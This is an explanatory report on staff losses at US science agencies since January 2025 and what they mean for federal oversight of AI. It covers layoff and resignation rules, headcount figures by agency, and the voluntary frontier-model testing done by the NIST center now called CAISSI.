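# The loss of PhD-trained staff from US science agencies and the government's capacity to oversee AI

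## What do PhD-trained staff do in the US government, and who oversees AI?

PhD-trained staff are federal employees who hold a doctorate and work in a science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health occupation. They run experiments in government laboratories, check the evidence behind new medicines, decide which university research gets public money, and explain technical claims to officials without a technical background. Since January 2025, the US agencies that employ them have lost PhD-trained staff much faster than they have hired them. Over the same period, more and more of those agencies have taken on work involving artificial intelligence (AI), including one that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) before companies release them.

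The argument that these departures left Washington unable to oversee AI depends on three claims: many experts left, the government became less able to assess AI as a result, and its decisions about AI got worse for that reason. Each claim can be true without the next. A department can lose a hundred fisheries biologists without becoming less able to judge a language model, and an office with no power to make decisions can lose its best machine learning researchers without deciding anything differently. Before counting departures, it helps to know what these employees do, on what terms they hold their jobs, and which agencies can make an AI company do something.

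### What the staff do

Much of the work that PhD-trained staff do in the US government is reading. A company that wants to sell a new drug sends its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where physicians, chemists and statisticians review the data and often rerun the company's analysis to check the result. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for university research, program officers pick outside reviewers for each proposal, weigh their reviews, and recommend which projects to fund. These jobs don't produce discoveries, but they require enough knowledge of the field to notice what an applicant has left out.

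Other staff do research themselves. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs its own laboratories and a research hospital, though it spends much more on grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, employs physicists, chemists and computer scientists to develop methods of measurement. Buyers need a common test to compare two companies' steel or the error rates of their face recognition software, and NIST staff develop such tests.

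Specialists also join inspections or analyze what inspectors bring back. An agency head who has to answer a company's lawyers or a senator will ask a specialist on staff whether the company's claim is plausible. Little of this advice is recorded, so its loss is hard to measure.

A doctorate is only a rough sign of these skills, since many good machine learning engineers never finished one. Analysts rely on it largely because personnel records include education.

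### Science agencies, regulators and the national laboratories

A science agency mainly does, funds or applies research. The usual examples are NIST, NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy (DOE). A regulator enforces rules on private companies. FDA covers medicines and medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers vehicles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers business practices in most other consumer markets. The two categories overlap. FDA has its own laboratories, and some analysts count it as a science agency while others do not, so a figure for departing scientists is hard to interpret without a list of the agencies it includes.

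NIST cannot require a developer to let it test an AI model, whereas a high-risk medical device stays off the market if its maker declines to give FDA the evidence it asks for.

The national laboratories fit neither group. DOE owns 17 of them, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge, but universities and companies run 16 of the 17 under contract and employ the scientists. Those scientists therefore do not appear in the personnel records published by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. A layoff at Livermore does not count as a federal departure, and an agency that has lost its own experts may still be able to borrow some from a contractor-run laboratory, whose staff are not included in any federal headcount.

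### The terms on which they work

Most federal scientists hold career appointments, which have no end date and are called "career-conditional" for roughly the first three years. Term appointments last for a fixed period of more than a year, and agencies use them for projects and for offices whose future is uncertain. NSF also relies on rotators, academics on loan who usually stay on their university's payroll while NSF reimburses the cost. Most rotators do not appear in OPM data. Because their loans are meant to end, a rotator's return to campus is not in itself a sign of trouble.

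New hires serve a probationary period, usually a year, in which an agency can dismiss them with little process. Under an April 2025 executive order (GovInfo), they no longer keep their jobs automatically when this period ends; the agency must act to keep them. OPM guidance (2025) requires an agency official to decide within the last 30 days whether to keep an employee and, if so, to certify in writing that doing so will advance the public interest. Dismissed probationers could previously appeal on limited grounds to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. Since September 2, 2026, under OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026), OPM itself hears a limited appeal instead.

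A reduction in force (RIF) is a formal layoff. OPM's *Reductions in Force (RIF)* explains that the agency abolishes positions, and regulations then determine who keeps a job. Under the rules that applied in 2025, agencies let temporary and term staff go before permanent staff, according to *Reductions In Force* (2025), a guide from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on the civil service. Agencies then ranked people in interchangeable jobs by tenure, veteran status, length of service and performance. OPM explained that agencies decided which jobs were interchangeable from the official position descriptions, not the qualifications of the people in them, so a rare skill did not protect an employee if the description did not mention it.

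In *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), set out different rules for layoff notices from September 2, 2026 onward, which rank employees mainly by performance. The top annual rating earns 7 points, the next 5 and "fully successful" 3. The agency adds up the points for the last three ratings, or multiplies by three if there is only one. A fairly new employee who has completed probation and has one top rating therefore gets 21 points, while a colleague with twenty years of service and three "fully successful" ratings gets 9. Veterans get 3 or 5 extra points, and length of service only breaks ties. The agency can release or keep probationary employees without ranking them, and it ranks no one if it is closing the whole unit within 180 days.

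Under the deferred resignation program (DRP), by contrast, employees chose to leave. On January 28, 2025, OPM emailed federal employees an offer. If they agreed to resign as of September 30, they would keep full pay and benefits until then, regardless of their workload, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deferred Resignation or “Fork in the Road”* (2025). Agencies generally put those who accepted on paid leave. In the Pentagon's version, they stayed officially "on the rolls" until their exit date, which could be as late as December 30, 2025, according to the Defense Civilian Personnel Advisory Service's *Deferred Resignation Program and Furlough Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). A scientist who stopped working in the spring can therefore appear in OPM data as an employee until the autumn or winter. The lag extends beyond 2025, because Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy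 group, found the Interior Department offering paid leave through September 2026 to staff who stopped work by April 29.

### The center that tests AI models, and its three names

The federal office closest to frontier AI is a small center inside NIST. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 (NIST, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick argued in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and said such standards would no longer hold innovators back. Since autumn 2026 the center has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

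The last change follows from an executive order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). President Trump told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI." He objected to the word "artificial" and said of the technology, "It's very powerful," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, so even a spam filter can qualify. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

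Statutes, old regulations and existing contracts keep the old wording, but agencies quickly changed their web pages. The day after the order, NIST edited *Super intelligence*, a page about AI that it first published in 2017. On its own page, *Super Intelligence*, NSF now describes itself as a major funder of "SI research."

The center's formal mission has barely changed since 2025. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named NIST laboratory. CAISSI is to be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Its staff help write guidelines and voluntary standards. They also lead unclassified evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, focusing on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.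 They compare American models with those of adversaries and look for backdoors in the adversaries' models. Their job also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

All the testing is done under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model is capable of. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated the terms. It also notes that no statute established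 the center.

### Which agencies can compel a company

Congress has passed no law requiring developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Oversight is spread across agencies that were mostly given their powers for other purposes.

| Agency | What it does about AI | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (Commerce) | Tests frontier models | No |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (Commerce) | Controls exports of AI chips and, since June 2026, of some models | Yes, by requiring a license; its authority over models is in dispute |
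| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security) | Defends civilian government networks against AI-enabled attacks | It can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but cannot hold back a model |
| National Security Agency, NSA (Defense) | Runs classified tests of models' hacking ability | No, developers take part voluntarily |
| FDA | Reviews medical devices that contain AI | Yes, it can keep a device off the market |
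| NHTSA | Oversees the safety of vehicles, including automated driving | Yes, it can demand data and order recalls |
| FTC | Polices unfair and deceptive practices | Yes, it can demand documents and sue |

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gives CISA and the NSA their roles (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order expressly rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major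 developer stays out, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem.

It is hard for an outsider to judge how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The White House finalized the details in August but had not published them by the time of a September report (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

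BIS has the strongest legal powers. One of its rules, in effect since November 2023 according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, requires a license to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another listed country, even if the chips are going elsewhere. On June 12, 2026, Lutnick applied export law to AI models as well. In a letter reported in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day.

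So the government can compel a frontier developer, at least in the short run, but it is unclear whether the law allows it to do so this way. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Customers use these models over the internet and do not receive a copy. Mayer Brown lawyers note in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill then before Congress would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the agency lacked it.

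The three product regulators have firmer legal authority, though each acts at a different stage. FDA reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles without advance approval from NHTSA, whose engineers look for defects once the cars are on the road. The FTC usually acts after a company has misled or harmed its customers. President Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), may narrow or redirect how the FTC uses its authority. According to Miller Johnson's *New executive order promotes minimally burdensome federal regulation of artificial intelligence*, the order called for a policy statement within 90 days on how the ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies to AI models, with particular attention to state laws that make developers alter truthful outputs.

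## How many scientists have left, and why?

In the year after January 2025, most of the main US science agencies lost between 15% and a third of their staff, while the federal workforce as a whole shrank by 10% to 12%. The gap is smaller when employees are counted by occupation instead of by agency. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), an analysis of OPM data for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), found that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% from 2024 to 2025, after falling by 8% from 1998 to 2024.

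It is harder to say how many of the people who left had doctorates. OPM records education, but most analysts group employees by agency, occupation or how they left, and science agencies also employ accountants, lawyers and technicians. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump's first year back in office* did compare education levels and found few noteworthy differences. If that holds for scientists with doctorates, their number also fell by about 10% in 2025. The loss among research scientists was probably larger, because they work mostly at agencies that shrank by more than the average. A net loss of 10% to 20% is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't give a headcount.

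For new hires, the nearest substitute is *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. It covers "professional" jobs, which normally require a degree in a particular field such as chemistry, engineering or law. Between late June 2025 and early January 2026, the Department of Agriculture lost 4,898 people in such jobs, about a quarter of all its departures, and hired 90. At the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, 1,512 left (42% of departures) and 612 joined. Some of the 612 may be patent examiners, since Commerce also runs the patent office. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* lists patent examining among the few occupations that grew.

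### Losses by agency

In the table below, the second and last columns come from Zhang, who used OPM data for 2025, and the third comes from GAO, which asked each agency for its own numbers. GAO's full-year comparison is by department or independent agency, so the table has no GAO figures for NIH, NIST, the US Geological Survey (USGS) or the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which are all part of larger departments.

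| Agency | Loss in 2025, OPM data | Loss from December 2024 to early January 2026, agencies' own data | Share of 2025 departures through the DRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Over 30% | 32.5% | Over 50% |
| NIH | About 20% | – | Under 20% |
| NOAA | About 20% | – | Under 20% |
| USGS | About 20% | – | Over 50% |
| NIST | 17% | – | Under 20% |
| DOE | 15% | 29.4% | Over 50% |
| NASA | 12%, later 24% | 20.7% | 63% |
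| Federal civilian workforce | About 10% | 11.3% (22 large agencies) | About half |

The two sets of figures are close for NSF but far apart for DOE, where GAO's number is almost twice Zhang's. Timing does not seem to explain the difference, because when Zhang added the data for January 2026, only NASA's percentage changed much. OPM's records may have been missing people. An earlier edition of GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), from February, shows that DOE had approved 4,238 employees for the DRP by the end of June 2025. Yet in the OPM data that Pew Research Center used, DOE's headcount had fallen by only 2,652 by December. Some of those approved will have changed their minds, but DOE also told GAO that 5,038 people left over the year and 512 joined. GAO's figure is probably more accurate.

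These percentages cover all staff, not just scientists, so a 17% fall in NIST's staff could mean it lost a larger or smaller share of its physicists. Zhang found that the biggest losses at science agencies were in administration and in program management and analysis, although the agencies together also lost thousands of people in engineering, health science and physical science.

### Why one total is 15,000 and another 118,000

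Zhang counted more than 15,000 departures from science agencies in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service put the loss at nearly 95,000 between September 2024 and December 2025, according to Government Executive's *Nearly 95k science employees left government as Trump downsized agency workforces*. In June 2026 the Partnership reported a loss of 117,840 between September 2024 and February 2026, or 14% of the staff of the agencies on its list.

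Most of the difference comes from which agencies each count includes. Zhang wrote about research agencies like those in the table. The Partnership covers eight sectors, from biomedical research to food and national parks, and includes the Forest Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Food Safety and Inspection Service. A park ranger who resigned from the National Park Service is therefore counted in the 118,000 but not in the 15,000. About 726,000 people still worked for agencies on the Partnership's list in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026). That is more than a third of all federal employees.

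The two organizations also measured different things. Zhang's 15,000 is the total number of people who left, without subtracting new hires. The Partnership's figure is the net fall in headcount after hiring, and it starts in September 2024, four months before President Trump took office.

The Partnership's own two figures also seem to cover slightly different sets of agencies. A loss of 95,000 that equals 11.9% implies a starting workforce of about 800,000, while a loss of 117,840 that equals 14% implies about 840,000. The Partnership probably added agencies to its list between the two counts. If so, the apparent loss of another 23,000 people in two months comes partly from the longer list and partly from DRP departures that OPM recorded around the turn of the year.

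The Partnership for Public Service emphasizes that science agencies accounted for 41% of the federal reduction, but they also employed about 36% of the workforce beforehand. Government Executive's *Weakening career staff while boosting political appointees at science agencies* reports that the federal workforce fell by 12.3% over the same period, not far below the 14% at agencies on the broad list. The loss looks much more concentrated among agencies that mainly do or fund research. The sector in which the Partnership puts NASA, NSF and NIST shrank by 23.4%, behind only parks and public lands at 27.4%. This narrower group is the better guide for questions about AI, because the broad list includes agencies like the Forest Service, where few people would have been asked about language models.

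### How the deferred resignation program delayed the record

NASA's figures show how misleading staffing data could be in 2025. Its plan for a government shutdown listed 18,218 employees at the end of September, slightly more than a year earlier, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. Zhang put the agency's loss at 12%, using Office of Personnel Management data through December. The next monthly update raised that figure to 24%, and 95% of the additional departures came through the deferred resignation program.

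Not all of these people stopped working in January. DRP participants generally stayed on the rolls during their paid leave, so agencies lost access to their knowledge before the data recorded their departures. According to GAO, NASA had approved only 878 people for the program by the end of June 2025, but more than 3,300 eventually left through it. NASA must have approved most of them in the second half of the year, with exit dates around the end of the year.

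The 24% figure also seems to leave out new hires, since it matches Zhang's count of more than 4,300 departures from a workforce of about 18,000. For the same agency and winter, GAO and Pew compared headcounts instead. GAO got 20.7%, and Pew, whose comparison stopped at December, got 6.3%.

Agencies across the government had approved 143,904 people for the DRP by the end of June 2025, but only 593 of them had officially left by then, GAO found. Almost 121,000 federal employees left in September, according to a Washington Post analysis described in The Daily Beast's *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Historic Exodus Under Trump Revealed*. By early January 2026, about 129,000 people had left through the program, GAO found. The others who had been approved withdrew, turned out to be ineligible, left by another route, or lost their approval because their agency decided it could not spare them.

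Losses have since slowed. Moynihan, in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, uses OPM data through August 2026 to put the net loss since January 2025 at about 280,000 people, or 12.1% of the federal workforce. Almost all of it happened in the first year. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, found that departures had returned to about their usual rate and that hiring was still about a quarter below normal, although NASA was making permanent hires at nearly five times its usual rate. The permanent workforce shrank by only about another 20,000 people between January and August.

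### How people left

Very few federal employees lost their jobs in a formal layoff. The 22 large agencies that gave GAO full data for 2025 reported the following departures.

| Way of leaving | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resignation or retirement | 172,527 | 45.7% |
| DRP | 128,589 | 34.0% |
| Dismissal for performance or conduct, expired temporary appointment, or similar | 39,848 | 10.5% |
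| Early retirement during a layoff or reorganization | 10,243 | 2.7% |
| Dismissal during a probationary or trial period | 6,697 | 1.8% |
| RIF | 6,331 | 1.7% |
| Resignation or retirement to avoid demotion or dismissal | 2,235 | 0.6% |
| Other, including death and transfer to another agency | 11,252 | 3.0% |

At the science agencies, the DRP accounted for about the same share of departures in 2025, roughly 5,000 of Zhang's 15,000, but the share varied widely by agency. More than half of those who left DOE, NSF and USGS used it. At NIST, only about 80 of more than 700 did. NOAA had many ordinary retirements, and NIH had a mix of layoffs and other exits. The 15,000 predates the update that revealed NASA's late departures, so the true share is higher.

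CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* gives a fuller breakdown for one science agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had 12,705 civil servants in March 2025. According to the union-backed estimate it describes, 3,539 had left by May 2026, including 857 who retired voluntarily, 837 who quit, 572 who were laid off, and 642 whose appointments expired or ended for other reasons. Another 271 were still on paid leave under a court order, more than a year after the cuts began, and were not allowed to do their regular work.

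On his first day back in office, Trump froze federal hiring, with exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. An order in October 2025 extended the freeze. New employees made up no more than 2% of the workforce at the science agencies in 2025, according to Zhang. NSF told GAO that it had hired 41 people while 621 left, and NASA told GAO that it had hired 412 while 4,646 left.

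The hiring freeze shrank the federal workforce almost as much as the rise in departures did, though firings have received more attention. Pew Research Center's figures show that about 193,000 people left the government in 2024 and 263,000 joined. In 2025, 348,000 left and 117,000 joined, which is 156,000 more departures and 147,000 fewer hires. An ordinary year's turnover would account for more than half of the 2025 departures. If hiring had stayed at its 2024 level, the workforce would have shrunk by about 85,000 instead of nearly 240,000.

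In February 2025 agencies began firing recent hires, who were still on probation, in large groups. Eos reports that NOAA fired hundreds of people, including forecasting scientists at the Weather Service and two flight directors for the aircraft that fly into hurricanes. Two federal district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees, but higher courts suspended both orders. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that OPM had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their staff. The government appealed, and the case was still open when GAO published its June 2026 review.

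The ruling did little to help many of those involved, because the court did not order agencies to reinstate them. Some people were fired and reinstated several times, according to Zhang, and others were on leave after being reinstated and did not return to work until as late as December.

The 6,697 dismissals in GAO's table are hard to interpret because they include newly promoted supervisors as well as new employees. Pew Research Center found that the share of federal workers with less than two years of service fell from 16.2% to 10.3% in 2025, but this is also ambiguous evidence of a loss of junior staff. A hiring freeze would produce a similar drop even if agencies fired nobody, because recent recruits would reach two years of service and no new ones would replace them.

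According to OPM data, NIH laid off 807 people through reductions in force in 2025, NASA laid off 13 and NSF four, and DOE, NOAA, NIST and USGS laid off no one this way. Of those at NIH, 340 worked in contracting and program management, 62 in writing and editing, and 50 in public affairs, while 71 worked in general health science, according to Zhang. The departments of Energy, Commerce, and Health and Human Services sent about 1,300 more layoff notices during the government shutdown that began in October 2025. A court blocked those layoffs, and the law that ended the shutdown in November canceled the notices and barred new reductions in force through January 30, 2026, according to GAO.

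Estimates of reductions in force (RIFs) across the government range from 6,331, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to 17,000, which the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025. The Partnership for Public Service found 10,436 in OPM data through January 2026. Over three quarters of those were at the Department of Health and Human Services and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). USAID, which the administration has dismantled, gave GAO no data. That probably accounts for much of the gap between GAO's count and the Partnership's.

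The figures for NSF mostly leave out rotators, the academics it borrows from universities. If NSF did not replace rotators whose loans ended, it lost more research expertise than the 32.5% suggests. If it kept replacing them, rotators are now a larger share of the people who choose what to fund.

### Did they choose to go?

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said in December 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the government that year, 92% of them voluntarily. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports that Kupor counted about 24,000 involuntary departures, 21,000 early retirements and buyouts, and 129,000 departures through routine attrition. The remaining 143,000 or so were presumably DRP participants. GAO's data are similar, though the share of departures classed as retirements or resignations is a little lower, at 83%. Kupor is right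 about most of the departures if "voluntary" means that the employee signed a resignation letter.

To accept the original offer, an employee only had to reply to the email from OPM with the single word "Resign." But Moynihan notes that the offer came with a warning that most agencies were likely to face restructuring and layoffs, and that many employees could lose their job protections. The administration had also ordered everyone back to the office. Eos reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has said of government bureaucrats, "We want to put them in trauma."

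Former employees told Government Executive that they had left under duress (*OPM says 92% of fed departures this year were voluntary*, 2025). At one Agriculture Department office, managers told staff that they would face a layoff or a forced move if they turned down the offer to leave. Colleagues and internal messages supported this account. Employees there had a week to decide, and when one asked to withdraw, the office refused. Others at the department received as many as 20 emails that week urging them to accept. A scientist who left the National Park Service said they took the offer to "protect my well-being." The scientist had pangs of regret but was on balance glad to have left after hearing from former colleagues about frozen funding. An OPM spokesperson replied that the program was "fully voluntary, full stop."

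Between May and July 2026, the Accountability and Reform Research Consortium, a network of researchers, surveyed more than 2,000 former career employees from 55 agencies. Over a quarter of them had taken the DRP. Of that group, Moynihan reports, almost three in four had faced an explicit or implied threat of losing their jobs. 57% disagreed that they had a genuine choice between staying and leaving, while 37% agreed, and 28% said they could easily have stayed another year.

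The respondents were not a random sample, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about how they left. The survey also covers all kinds of federal employees, so its results may not apply to scientists. Fewer than 4% of DRP participants in the survey said they had planned to leave anyway, which looks too low to be typical. Some of those who spoke to Government Executive had already intended to retire and collected extra pay before they did. Haddad found that retirements in 2026 were running slightly below normal, partly because so many eligible people had left the year before. Some of the 2025 losses were therefore retirements that would have happened within a year or two.

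Even so, the survey and the interviews fit the timing of the departures better than Kupor's description does. Federal employees had no shared private reason to resign in 2025. So many left because the government, which wanted them to go, paid them to resign and gave many of them reason to think they would lose their jobs if they stayed. The prospect of a RIF contributed more than the small number of completed RIFs suggests.

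The program's effect on an agency's expertise depends on who would otherwise have stayed, and little on how freely they chose to leave. In the survey, 79% of DRP participants said they would probably still be in federal service without the program and the conditions around it. For the reasons above, that share is likely too high for DRP participants in general, but even a much lower share would suggest that the program did more than relabel normal turnover.

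The DRP also gave agencies limited control over whom they lost. A RIF follows a ranking, however crude, while the DRP was open to most full-time employees. Agencies could cancel an approval to avoid a critical vacancy, and sometimes did. Moynihan argues from basic economics that people with the most marketable skills were the most likely to accept, since they could expect to find other work. This is a plausible prediction for anyone who could get a job at a technology company, but it is not a finding. By June 2026, agencies had hired replacements into the same kinds of jobs as 20,557 DRP leavers, on average 1.4 grades lower, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Rehired for Over 20K Roles After Deferred Resignations, Analysis Finds*. OPM responded that about 85% of those who left had not been replaced, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under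 the deferred resignation programs*.

### What the personnel data leave out

OPM started a new data website in January 2026 and has updated it every month since, whereas its previous site was often badly out of date. GAO notes that OPM also publishes the results of its quality checks and a list of files that agencies have not submitted. Agencies still report both hires and departures late, so the figures for the most recent months always look better or worse than they will later.

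OPM also withheld the employee's place of work or pay in nearly half of its records for December 2025, and Pew Research Center dropped both subjects from its analysis because the gaps could have skewed the results. Redactions also make it hard to tell how many scientists are new. Zhang points out that OPM redacted the length of service of more than 200 of DOE's physical science employees in 2025. Only 12 of the rest appeared to have less than a year of service, down from 116 in 2024, but the real number could be far higher.

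Firings are also difficult to trace because OPM merged dismissals for conduct and performance, once a separate category, with deaths and other exits under "other separations," according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*. Agencies had recorded many of the probationary firings as conduct or performance dismissals. Haddad could not separate out the probationary firings in the newer monthly files either.

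For AI oversight, the largest omissions from OPM's public data are contractors and the staff of intelligence agencies. The contractors include the scientists at most of DOE's national laboratories, and the intelligence agencies include the NSA, which tests the hacking ability of AI models. The totals above therefore exclude any specialists the NSA has lost or hired since January 2025.

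## How many of those who left could have assessed AI?

More than 350,000 people left the federal government in 2025. Probably several hundred of them had jobs that called for AI skills, and far fewer had ever tested a model for dangerous abilities. This rough estimate is based on job advertisements and on what happened to one group of recent AI hires. It leaves out the biologists, chemists and physicists who may know little about machine learning but can tell whether a model's advice on making a weapon would work.

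### Which sciences matter for judging AI

A machine learning engineer can set up a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and run it thousands of times. But only someone who has grown viruses in a laboratory can judge whether the model's instructions would work and whether they contain anything a student couldn't find in a textbook. Chemists make the same judgments about nerve agents. Nuclear weapons require similar expertise, although they are not among the listed priorities of the federal center that tests AI models. Because much of the knowledge about them is classified, few people outside the government and its contractors could make those judgments.

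Statistics and measurement matter for any test. If two models score 60% and 65% on different samples of 100 questions, a statistician would notice that the gap could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about seven points. A measurement scientist would also ask whether the questions measure the intended ability, or whether the answers were in the models' training data.

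The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) sorts AI security experts into eight groups, including model evaluation and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), hardware, data forensics and risk governance. None of the eight is biology or chemistry, so an agency that recruited only from this list could test a model for bioweapons risks but might not be able to judge the results.

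Many of the scientists who left worked on subjects with little bearing on assessing AI, such as fisheries, soils, forests and glaciers. Weather forecasting is a borderline case because forecasters now use machine learning. Some atmospheric scientists therefore know it well, though they may never have tested a language model.

The evidence is patchy for the fields that do matter. NIST, which specializes in measurement, lost 17% of its staff. In statistics, Heckman (2026) reports in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau had heavy staffing losses, and that experts say the lost expertise will take time to replace. Most statisticians there work on surveys, so losing them probably matters more for tracking AI's effect on jobs than for testing models.

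The nuclear weapons program had about 1,800 federal employees overseeing more than 55,000 contract workers, according to Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes*. The February 2025 firings affected these federal employees, but most weapons scientists work for the contractors. In biology, NIH's staff shrank by about a fifth, though few of the people it laid off were scientists. Zhang also found that the Office of Naval Research, which funds university research for the Navy, including work on AI, lost more than 400 people, or about 14%.

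Even a virologist's departure affects AI oversight only if someone testing an AI model would have consulted that virologist. It is unclear how often testers consulted agency scientists before 2025. Agencies may have lost a lot of relevant knowledge that nobody was using to assess AI.

### Most computing staff ran government systems

Agencies lost many computing staff, the obvious group in which to look for AI expertise. Between January 20 and December 31, 2025, 19,519 people left federal jobs in IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired about 2,290 people, or one for every 8.5 who left. Pew Research Center's figures imply about one hire for every three departures across the whole government. Computing staff made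 up 5.5% of departures but about 7% of the net loss.

Layoffs forced out only about 450 of them. Using the same OPM release, MeriTalk (2026) found that 52% of the people who left IT management and telecommunications jobs took the DRP. That is well above the 34% that GAO found for all departures, but close to Zhang's estimate of about half. It is therefore weak evidence for Moynihan's prediction that people with marketable skills would be the most likely to accept.

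MeriTalk counted 17,074 departures from IT management and telecommunications. Subtracting those from Nextgov/FCW's total leaves about 2,445 people in computer science, computer engineering and data science, the group most likely to have included people who could assess an AI model. Perhaps 15 of the 2,445 were laid off.

Neither outlet reported how many of the 2,445 had doctorates. An analyst could at least estimate the number from the individual records in OPM's *Data Downloads*, which run through September 2026, although OPM has redacted some fields.

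Most of the larger group kept government systems running. The Defense Department lost the most IT and telecommunications staff through the DRP, at 3,357, followed by Treasury with 1,462, Agriculture with 643 and Veterans Affairs with 600. Nextgov/FCW reports that the departures stalled the overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis, slowed the modernization of tax systems, and left a health benefits program for postal workers at risk of failing. These problems are serious but have little to do with the government's ability to judge an AI model. Cybersecurity is the main exception, because people who defend networks are well placed to assess what a model with strong hacking skills could do to those networks.

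Even data scientists often build tools for their own agency. OPM, for example, advertised for a data scientist to do research, data analysis and "machine learning application development" in its staffing center. Someone in that job might well be able to evaluate a frontier model, but the job is to help the government hire people.

Job listings give a rough idea of how many of these staff worked on AI. Since 2016 the government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings, and a little over 1,600 of them, just under 3%, mention AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). If the same share of the 19,519 people who left worked on AI, that would be about 560.

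The real number could easily be half or twice that. One listing can fill several jobs, and many people learn machine learning without their job description mentioning it. The share of listings that mention AI also rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024, so recent hires were much more likely than long-serving staff to have been recruited for AI work.

### The AI hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

Many of those recent hires came through the "AI talent surge," a recruitment drive President Biden launched with an executive order on October 30, 2023. In the month after the order, the federal technology programs taking part received almost four times as many applications for AI jobs as before, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

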